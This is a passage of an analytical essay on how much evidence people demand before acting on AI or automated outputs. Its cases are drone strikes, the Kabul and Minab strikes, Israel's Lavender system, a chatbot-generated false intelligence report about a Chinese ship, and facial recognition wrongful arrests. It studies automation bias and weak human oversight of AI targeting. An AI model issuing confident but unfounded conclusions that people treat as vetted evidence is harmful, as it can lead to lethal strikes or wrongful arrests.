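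It's harder to show that the rule caused the fall in civilian deaths. Raman and colleagues chose July 2011 partly by searching the data for a break in the trend, which makes a sudden drop at that date easier to find. Their model estimates 12 fewer civilian deaths a month, but in their most cautious tests the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. By 2011 the US had also killed many of the most important targets, and those who remained may have changed their habits. But they found no sudden change in the number of strikes or in combatant deaths, so a simple reduction in strikes can't explain a sudden drop in civilian deaths.

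The record improved further after Obama's speech in 2013. Bennett-Jones counts 42 later strikes in Pakistan, which killed between zero and six civilians, compared with 416 to 953 in the 371 strikes before the speech. This doesn't establish near certainty, because even if none of the 42 strikes harmed a civilian, the true risk could still have been as high as 7% per strike. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* warns that civilian deaths from air strikes are difficult to recognise, so the counts may also be too low.

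Lushenko concludes in *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* that protecting civilians this way involved no trade-off with military needs. The data from Pakistan can't support that, because they don't show how many attacks were later carried out by people the US might have killed under looser rules. Raman and colleagues, including Lushenko, also mention an American campaign in Afghanistan to reward soldiers for holding fire, which saved civilians but led to more American deaths.

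A weapon is not safer for civilians just because its crew can watch the target for longer. Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as attacks by conventional aircraft, according to Common Dreams (2013). Drones and piloted aircraft may have had different kinds of target, so this doesn't show that drones were less accurate.

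### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. Three days later, an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The strike killed ten civilians, including seven children.

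CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), a press briefing transcript, gives McKenzie's account of the evidence. In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, some conflicting. Several mentioned a white Corolla. As many as six drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. The drones followed the car for eight hours while men collected a bag, unloaded jugs, and later loaded the car with what analysts took to be explosives.

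The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* explains that the bag held a laptop from his boss and the containers held water for his home, where the supply was unreliable. The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan. The team did not recognise one of his stops as the aid organisation's office. According to Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian casualties, someone interviewed for the military's first investigation cited how "carefully" and "gingerly" the car was loaded.

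Bayes' rule shows how several weak clues can make analysts confident. Suppose the car's visit to the compound meant a 5% chance that it was carrying a bomb. If analysts thought that each of four later observations multiplied the odds by 4, they would be 93% sure. But innocent drivers also carry bags and load their cars with care. If each observation actually multiplied the odds by only 1.2, the probability would be about 10%. Watching for longer makes this error worse if analysts count every ambiguous act as support for what they already believe.

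The team worked to a standard of "reasonable certainty" because this was a self-defence strike. A lower threshold than usual was defensible after the attack three days earlier, since a missed car bomb could have killed many people. But the military had closed the airport gates, which reduced the harm a bomb could do. The main failure was that analysts misread the evidence. If they were as sure as they seemed, the strike might have gone ahead under a stricter rule too.

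The attackers waited for the car to stop, and they set the missile to explode inside it to limit the blast. The missile hit the car as planned, so better aim could not have saved Ahmadi. The missile's precision may have made a strike in a residential courtyard seem acceptable, though McKenzie attributed the decision to the threat.

The team also failed to see the children. Video showed at least one child in the compound two minutes before launch, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Just Security cites reports that CIA analysts had noticed signs of children but that their warning did not reach the team in time.

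The next day, Major General Hank Taylor of the Joint Staff told reporters in a briefing broadcast by CNN (2021) that "significant secondary explosions" indicated a large amount of explosives in the car. McKenzie later said that the fireball, which the military had taken as proof that it was right, had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car. The military had made a similar mistake in Syria in 2016, when it took reflections from a nearby building for secondary explosions and then bombed what was probably a cotton gin.

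Officials defended the Kabul strike until a New York Times investigation cast doubt on it, and McKenzie apologised on 17 September. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the decision. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that his team interviewed 29 people and found "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of the law of war and recommended no discipline. The belief that the car was a threat "was not unreasonable; it just turned out to be incorrect", he told reporters. His finding follows from a legal standard based on the information commanders had, under which a strike that kills ten civilians can still be lawful.

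Said recommended measures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during operations and a review of how teams check for civilians. He blamed much of the failure on a lack of time, although McKenzie had insisted that the strike was not rushed. Khan found that misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance, so more time might not have been enough. A team assigned to argue that the driver was innocent, which Said also proposed, would have addressed misidentification more directly.

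In May 2023 the US announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader in Syria, where Biden's near-certainty rules did not apply. The strike killed Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer who was with his sheep. According to Airwars, an American official admitted more than a month later that "we are no longer confident we killed a senior AQ official".

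## AI-generated target lists and intelligence in Gaza and the Iran war

The analysts in Kabul watched one car for eight hours. AI systems can now propose thousands of targets, too many for people to study each one that long. The people who approve strikes therefore have to decide how much evidence to gather beyond what the software provides. Militaries publish almost nothing about how they decide this, so accounts of the three best-known episodes come largely from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists.

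### Lavender in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that was trained to recognize the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

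About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had chosen someone. One source, in a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was a man. Because the armed groups' fighters are men, this check could catch a woman on the list but not a man whom Lavender had marked wrongly.

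If 10% of 37,000 entries were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who didn't belong on it. A sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true number could be roughly 2,500 to 5,000. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so 3,700 errors would mean Lavender wrongly marked only about one person in 600. The number of these wrongly marked people the army attacked is unknown.

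At 20 seconds each, reviewing the whole list takes about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. At an hour each, it would take 100 analysts a little over nine weeks. If that longer check caught half the errors, it would remove 1,850 wrongly marked people, one for every 20 hours of work. Some real militants would have moved or fought during the delay. But it's hard to think of any harm from the delay that would justify leaving an innocent person on the list to save 20 hours of an analyst's time.

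The 90% figure also applied only to the cut-off score and the definition of a militant in use when the staff took the sample. Abraham's sources said that the army had no fixed cut-off and that the numbers changed with how broadly it defined a Hamas operative. At times the definition was broad enough to include police and civil defence workers. A lower cut-off could add many doubtful names without raising the list's average error rate by much. Because the check was for affiliation with Hamas, a civilian employee of the Hamas government could count as a correct result.

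The army's rules on how many bystanders a strike could kill probably mattered more than Lavender's errors. The officers said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. It often attacked junior militants at home with unguided bombs, to save precise ones for more important targets. The Conversation describes another system in the same report, called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to their family. If an average strike killed five bystanders, 100 strikes would kill 500, plus ten people whom Lavender had misidentified. Halving Lavender's error rate would save five lives, while reducing the average bystander deaths per strike from five to four would save 100.

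The Israeli military disputes much of this account. In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of every strike. Both accounts could be partly true, because a written rule can require an independent examination that hurried staff carry out in 20 seconds. Records of how long reviewers took and how many of Lavender's suggestions they rejected would do much to settle the question, but the military has not released them.

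*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites later Washington Post reporting and calls the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". It attributes the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If that is right, the reviewers did not show automation bias, but commanders still set a low evidence threshold.

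If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender is an unusually direct example of a reliability figure replacing independent evidence. They said that before the war, officers had to build a case against each person, and the army reserved this kind of attack on homes for senior militants. Once the war began, officers relied on the system's average accuracy instead of building each case. The tool's accuracy was only part of the reason. After Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, commanders wanted far more targets and accepted far more civilian deaths, and a 90% result on a sample doesn't explain either change.

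### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a United Nations mission put the total at 157. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The US has not formally accepted responsibility, although the admiral in charge of the campaign later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

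The school was one of more than 1,000 targets hit within 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces managed the campaign with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports and helps staff choose and plan strikes. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

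Most accounts agree that the underlying error was an outdated record. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and American databases still listed it as an IRGC facility. Just Security notes that the IRGC's navy used other buildings on the same block, which were lawful targets. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. The investigation reported that satellite images had for years shown walls around the school, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, and that some analysts had noticed but nobody had updated the main targeting database. A letter from Senator Kaine's office cites public reports that one analyst raised doubts as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating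 the school as a target.

Each revalidation may have made the target look better supported without adding any evidence. Reviewers who consult the same old record five times still have only one piece of evidence, and a recommendation from Maven based on that record would not add another.

The military had a procedure for getting independent evidence. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that intelligence officers are supposed to check old target data against current imagery. Cohen reported for CNN in July 2026, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that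 it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Heeding such warnings can prevent errors with little effort. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 records carry a warning, and that 5% of those are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the others. Checking just the 100 flagged records would remove five of the seven or so errors on the list. If Cohen's sources are right, the commanders' mistake was nearly the reverse of automation bias, because they overrode a warning from their own information system. They acted on less evidence than their procedures required. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires.

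Accounts conflict over the AI's role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people, and notes that reviewers who didn't compare old and new satellite photographs had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The reported warnings weaken that defence, since they gave reviewers a reason to make the comparison. Bloomberg's sources listed heavy reliance on AI and compressed timelines among the causes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays another Bloomberg report, that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The Pentagon says that Maven doesn't independently select targets and that human commanders decide on every strike. Both claims can be true, because software can recommend a target without selecting it, but neither establishes how closely anyone examined the recommendation.

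Maven's speed may have mattered more than any one recommendation. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an American unit using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A commander who can process 1,000 targets in a day may feel pressure to supply 1,000, including some from old files. But militaries prepared long target lists and struck from outdated records before they had AI, and we can't tell from the public evidence whether a slower campaign would have avoided hitting the school. We also can't judge how reliable the list was from one known error. Even if 99% of the entries were right, the first 13,000 strikes would include 130 on wrong targets, and somebody would have to investigate the other sites to find them.

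The inquiry remains unpublished. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the findings submitted in April needed more work because the failures went back years.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the military has since made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also draw on more public information and must do more to refresh planned targets before a strike. But Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases, and new alerts will do little good if commanders can bypass them as easily as they reportedly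 bypassed the old ones.

There is little evidence on whether Maven reduces civilian harm overall, and what exists is discouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Its effect is hard to isolate because the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and because the first Trump administration loosened the rules on who could be a target in 2017. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Each extra detection gives a commander another chance to fire, even though detecting a vehicle does not show who is in it.

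### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war because of a false intelligence report. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst also had AI write up this conclusion in the usual format for intelligence reports, which then went out to others in the military.

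Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

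The second use of AI made the report look more familiar but added no support for its conclusion. Readers of a standard report usually assume that an analyst has weighed its sources, so, like the team in Kabul, they could become much surer than the evidence warranted. Commanders could send a boarding party without lowering their evidence threshold, because the format made the evidence seem stronger than it was.

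Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from, but that AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment". Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but confirming it would require knowing what the analyst did with the chatbot's answer. The analyst might have accepted it without opening the manifest, or checked the manifest and misread an ambiguous entry.

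CNN didn't establish what the ship was carrying, and the public accounts don't include what the analyst asked, how often the chatbot was right on similar questions, or what prompted officials to take a second look. The episode can't show that anyone's evidence threshold fell, because there is no comparable case from before the analyst had AI. It does show that people lost track of where the evidence came from as it passed from one person to the next. According to CNN, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

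The last check worked, and the preparations may have been reasonable. Sending up aircraft on weak evidence does little harm if somebody verifies the report before an armed team boards a Chinese ship. But this relies heavily on one late check, which might not happen if the ship were about to reach port.

### Experiments with cadets and the public

None of these episodes shows how the same people would have judged the same evidence without AI. Experiments can, although with much lower stakes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and asked whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After participants answered, an adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, usually gave its own identification, and they could change theirs. The researchers randomised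 whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. Describing an AI as extensively tested raised that rate by only about two percentage points. The effect was larger among people who had answered every practice question correctly, with 20% changing their answers for the tested AI and 16% for the untested one. People with a little knowledge of AI changed their answers more than those with none or a lot. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as automation bias peaking among people who know just enough to be overconfident about the technology.

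However, changing an answer could be reasonable. Participants averaged 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored 50%. Someone who is nearly guessing should take advice from almost any adviser that seems competent, and these participants had no way to know that the advice was wrong half the time.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university:

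| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted estimate) | 8% | 18% |

The cadets took more account than the public did of how well tested the adviser was, and were less likely to follow a wrong AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain this, though they can't prove it. The estimate in the last row adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways, and they took part three years later. They were also students earning a little course credit, and an officer with a long list of targets and a commander asking for more may behave differently.

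The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues intended to count only cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their total of 516 trials for the cadets almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds in which those cadets would have received any AI advice. The 45% therefore seems to include many cases where the person's first answer was right, the AI agreed, and there was nothing to change.

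The experiment tested whether people follow a bad recommendation. It couldn't test whether they overlook a problem the system fails to flag, which is closer to what happened at Minab if nothing in Maven indicated that the building was a school. In the flight simulations, people missed many such failures when the automation's reliability was constant and they had other work to do.

Military crews have made fatal errors both by trusting automated systems and by rejecting their output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and crews went along with the automated settings, killing three people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian,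 but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### Using AI to question a target

Like the crew of the Vincennes, the commanders who approved the Minab strike had information that could have stopped them. Public information already showed a school at the site, and the new walls were visible in satellite images. AI could be good at finding such information. A person comparing old and new satellite images of thousands of buildings will get tired and miss things, but software can compare them for every target on the morning of the strike, and search maps and school websites as well.

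This would be independent evidence as long as the software used sources other than the database entry it was checking. If the software can only pause a strike until a person has looked, a false alarm usually causes a delay of an hour or two, while missing a school can lead to more than 100 deaths. By the cost formula, the software should therefore raise a flag even when the chance of a civilian site is small, and many false alarms would be acceptable. Summers (2026) similarly argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that governments should redesign oversight so that the technology that speeds up targeting also improves the scrutiny of targets.

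Targets that the software clears might then get less human attention, as happened with mammograms that AI tagged as normal. The software would also find only what its sources contain, and a family that moved into a former barracks last week may not appear in any image or listing. A pause that commanders can skip when in a hurry offers little protection on the first day of a war.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. They could instead use some of the saved labour to check targets. If Maven really lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000, adding 200 people for verification would bring the total to only 220. If those 200 people each worked 160 hours in a month, they could spend almost two and a half hours on each of 13,000 targets.

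## Facial recognition matches and arrests

When police have a picture of a suspect but no name, facial recognition software can suggest one. A detective then has to decide how much more evidence to gather before making an arrest. Militaries rarely reveal how they make such decisions, but arrests lead to court cases, whose files often show which checks officers skipped.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

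A search begins with a *probe image*, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a string of numbers and compares these with the numbers for every face in a *gallery*, such as a mugshot database. It returns a list of similar faces, usually with the closest first, and a person compares them with the probe and picks one or none. An expert statement from NACDL (2019), an association of American defence lawyers, describes lists of 200 or more candidates in New York. If each person appears in the gallery once, at least 199 candidates on a list of 200 are the wrong person, however good the software is.

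An agency can shorten the list of candidates by keeping only faces above a set similarity score, but a large gallery will still produce false matches. Suppose the software mistakes one person for another once in a million comparisons. A search of ten million faces then yields about ten false candidates. If the culprit is also on the list, a candidate picked at random has a one-in-eleven chance of being the right person. Software ten times as accurate would yield only about one false candidate, but a gallery of 100 million faces would bring the number back to ten, cancelling the gain in accuracy. Police may still have good reason to use the larger gallery, since it is more likely to include the culprit.

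The false candidates also look like the culprit, so a witness's pick from a photo lineup is weaker evidence than usual. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time and a given innocent person 5% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 12, which raises the chance of guilt from one in eleven to about 55%. But if the innocent person is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 40% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the chance rises to 13%. A detective who treats the witness as independent evidence counts the resemblance twice, much as the radiologists double-counted evidence when the AI had read the same X-ray.

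NIST, the US standards institute, reported in 2018 that facial recognition software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. Those figures cover only searches for people whose photographs were in the database. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, every candidate the software returns is innocent, and a better algorithm may just find a closer lookalike.

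Police images are also much worse than test images. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that the software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but that no one has independently tested it the way police typically use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that many searches use low-resolution images of partly hidden faces.

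In federal tests in 2019, some software falsely matched Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men. Biometric Update reports that the most accurate algorithms now show very small differences between groups.

### Arrests on a match alone

American police need probable cause to arrest someone, which means enough facts for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. The US Supreme Court has declined to express this as a percentage, but a one-in-eleven chance would be hard to defend. Many police departments therefore tell officers to treat a facial recognition match only as a lead.

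In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A state examiner had picked his photograph from hundreds that facial recognition software returned for a poor surveillance image. "I loved his facial hair growth pattern," she later testified. Police then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had only watched the video, and the contractor chose Williams. Police had no eyewitness, and nobody had established that Williams was near the shop on the day of the theft. The city had no policy on facial recognition when police ran the search, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page by the ACLU, which represented Williams. The city later paid him $300,000.

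Written policies have not prevented similar arrests elsewhere. The Post identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Only 23 departments' records were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of those departments had arrested people without other evidence, in most cases against their own rules. These figures don't show what share of arrests lacked other evidence, and departments that keep detailed records may not be typical.

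Some officers seem to have badly overestimated the software. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". If officers believed that, they misjudged the strength of the evidence rather than knowingly accepting a lower probability of guilt, so lectures about high standards of proof would not have corrected them.

A detective in the St Louis area spent months trying to identify two men who had attacked a security guard at a train station. He then ran a blurry image of a man in a hood and a surgical mask through facial recognition software, and built a case against one of the men it returned, Christopher Gatlin. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. He first leaned towards another man's photograph, and an officer then steered him to Gatlin's. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release, before prosecutors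 dropped the charges. The guard probably wouldn't have identified anyone in a fair lineup, and the police probably wouldn't have had a suspect without the software.

Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after false matches between 2019 and August 2025. Their account and the Post's show how simple the missing checks often were:

| Person | Police force and year of arrest | Evidence that police overlooked or didn't seek |
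|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey, 2019 | DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | His tattooed arms |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | Her pregnancy, then at eight months |
| Jason Vernau | Miami, 2024 | The time of the transaction and his bank records |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida, 2024 | Whether he could have been in the city |
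| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | His height and weight, eight inches and 70 pounds more than the suspect's |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota, 2025 | Whether she could have been in the state |

The software correctly identified Vernau as the man in the bank's video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque. A correct match doesn't help police find a suspect if the image shows someone else.

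Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent six months in jail and sued for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges that police used a false facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

Another grandmother, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, also spent six months in jail, over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator had emailed the suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from facial recognition, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. This made one unverified search look like an identification supported by a separate investigation, much as the chatbot's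 error about the Chinese ship became a standard intelligence report. Detectives compared the photographs themselves but never checked whether Williams had been in Maryland, though her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma.

Police also made arrests on weak identifications long before they had this software. The Post cites 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness, more than a quarter of the total. In the facial recognition cases, officers acted on less evidence than their departments' rules required. But nobody has compared how much evidence the same departments required before and after they began using the software, so these cases can't show that the threshold fell.

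### How well people check a face match

Departments rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested how well people do this. Volunteers decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with an aid whose accuracy they knew:

| Accuracy of the aid alone | People's accuracy without the aid | With the aid |
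|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

The good aids helped, but people would have done much better by copying the aids' answers. The 97.6% aid helped only slightly more than the 92.9% one, although the figures come from separate experiments. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* and found that people's use of the aid was "highly inefficient", close to the worst strategies they modelled. McCarley and Bartlett had found the same neglect of good advice with simpler alarms.

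People also adopt some of an aid's errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people answered alone, then saw the output of a 92.3%-accurate aid and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%. By the paper's counts, people abandoned 1,513 wrong answers when the aid was right and 138 correct answers when it was wrong. They followed the aid most when they had been guessing. When they had less time to look at the faces, they relied on the aid more and their accuracy improved more.

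People would have made fewer mistakes on these tasks by trusting the software more. But half of the pairs showed the same person, and the software was right more than nine times in ten. A police candidate list contains mostly or only wrong people, and the software's reliability on a blurry image is unknown. A detective who hears in the news or a sales pitch that the software is 99% accurate may apply that figure to a candidate with a one-in-eleven chance of being the culprit.

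Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people were equally accurate whether the system gave them a similarity score or only a yes or no. With only a yes or no, though, they shifted towards answering "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people candidate lists of eight similar faces from a passport database. As Carragher and Hancock summarise the results, people found the right face on only 45% of the lists that contained it. When the right face was missing, they correctly rejected the whole list 45% of the time, so they usually chose an innocent person. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

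In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 people compared a suspect with three lookalikes who were presumably innocent. Each lookalike had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the face with the highest score 4.2 for similarity to the suspect and the face with the lowest score 3.2. About 74% identified one of the three as the culprit, although they could have chosen "none of them".

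The score changed these people's ratings of how alike two faces looked, which is harder to justify than letting a high score from a good system raise an estimate of guilt. An examiner who has seen the score and agrees that the faces look alike is therefore partly repeating the software's output. A simple remedy is to shuffle the list and hide the scores until the examiner has made a choice, as some fingerprint examiners recommend for their own searches.

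### Rules that require other evidence

Detroit's settlement with Williams addresses the problem of lookalikes (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice*, 2024). Police may not arrest someone or ask for a warrant based only on a match and a lineup identification. They also need independent and reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone location data. They can't hold a photo lineup until they have some reason besides the match to believe that the suspect committed the crime. The officer who runs the lineup must not know which photo shows the suspect, and the witness must have seen the culprit in person.

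Police may use the software only to investigate violent crimes and the most serious home invasions, where failing to find the culprit does the most harm. This rules out its use for a shop theft like the one police blamed on Williams.

Examiners must also report how many other photographs of the candidate are in the gallery. This check is useful and takes little effort. If the gallery has six pictures of a man and the search ranked only one of them highly, the resemblance may be an accident of lighting or angle.

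Detroit also requires a second examiner and a supervisor to approve each match, and two commanding officers to approve any arrest that follows. These extra approvals are the weaker part of the rules. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes a police statement that the department introduced three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest. Detroit police still arrested Woodruff in 2023.

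When a system identifies someone at a distance by comparing them with a database, the EU's AI Act (2024) prohibits acting on the identification until at least two people with suitable training and authority have separately verified it. The Act allows an exception for police, border, migration and asylum work where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so police may not have to meet it before making an arrest.

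A second reviewer helps less when both people make the same mistakes. If each accepts 30% of false matches, both will accept 9% if their errors are independent, but 30% if the same close lookalikes fool everyone. Requiring agreement also discards correct matches, 36% of them if each person independently rejects 20%. Two people who confirm a face still haven't checked whether its owner was in the city or whether the bank sent the right video. Detroit's requirement for different evidence would catch those errors, but police will sometimes have to leave a guilty person free because they have nothing else.

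Such a rule works only if officers follow it. In the known wrongful arrests the Post examined, police had no independent evidence linking the person to the crime, so following Detroit's rule would have prevented them all. But St Louis already had a warning in its policy, and so, according to a lawsuit, did the police in Florence, Kentucky. A detective there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank.

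In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's suit proceed and refused, at this stage, to give the detective immunity. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling does not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges. But if officers may have to pay damages for such arrests themselves, they have a reason to make the phone call that would clear an innocent person.

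### Known errors without a total

Fourteen known wrongful arrests in six and a half years could mean that the practice is dangerous or that errors are rare, depending on how many arrests the software contributed to in that time. Fourteen is 1.4% of 1,000 arrests but 0.014% of 100,000. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) refers to hundreds of arrests, but police often don't mention the software in their reports, and most states have no law that explicitly requires them to.

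The number of known wrongful arrests is also a minimum, because defendants who never learn about the search can't challenge it, and innocent people sometimes plead guilty. Williams's lawyer told Fortune (2024) that people charged after a match and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty.

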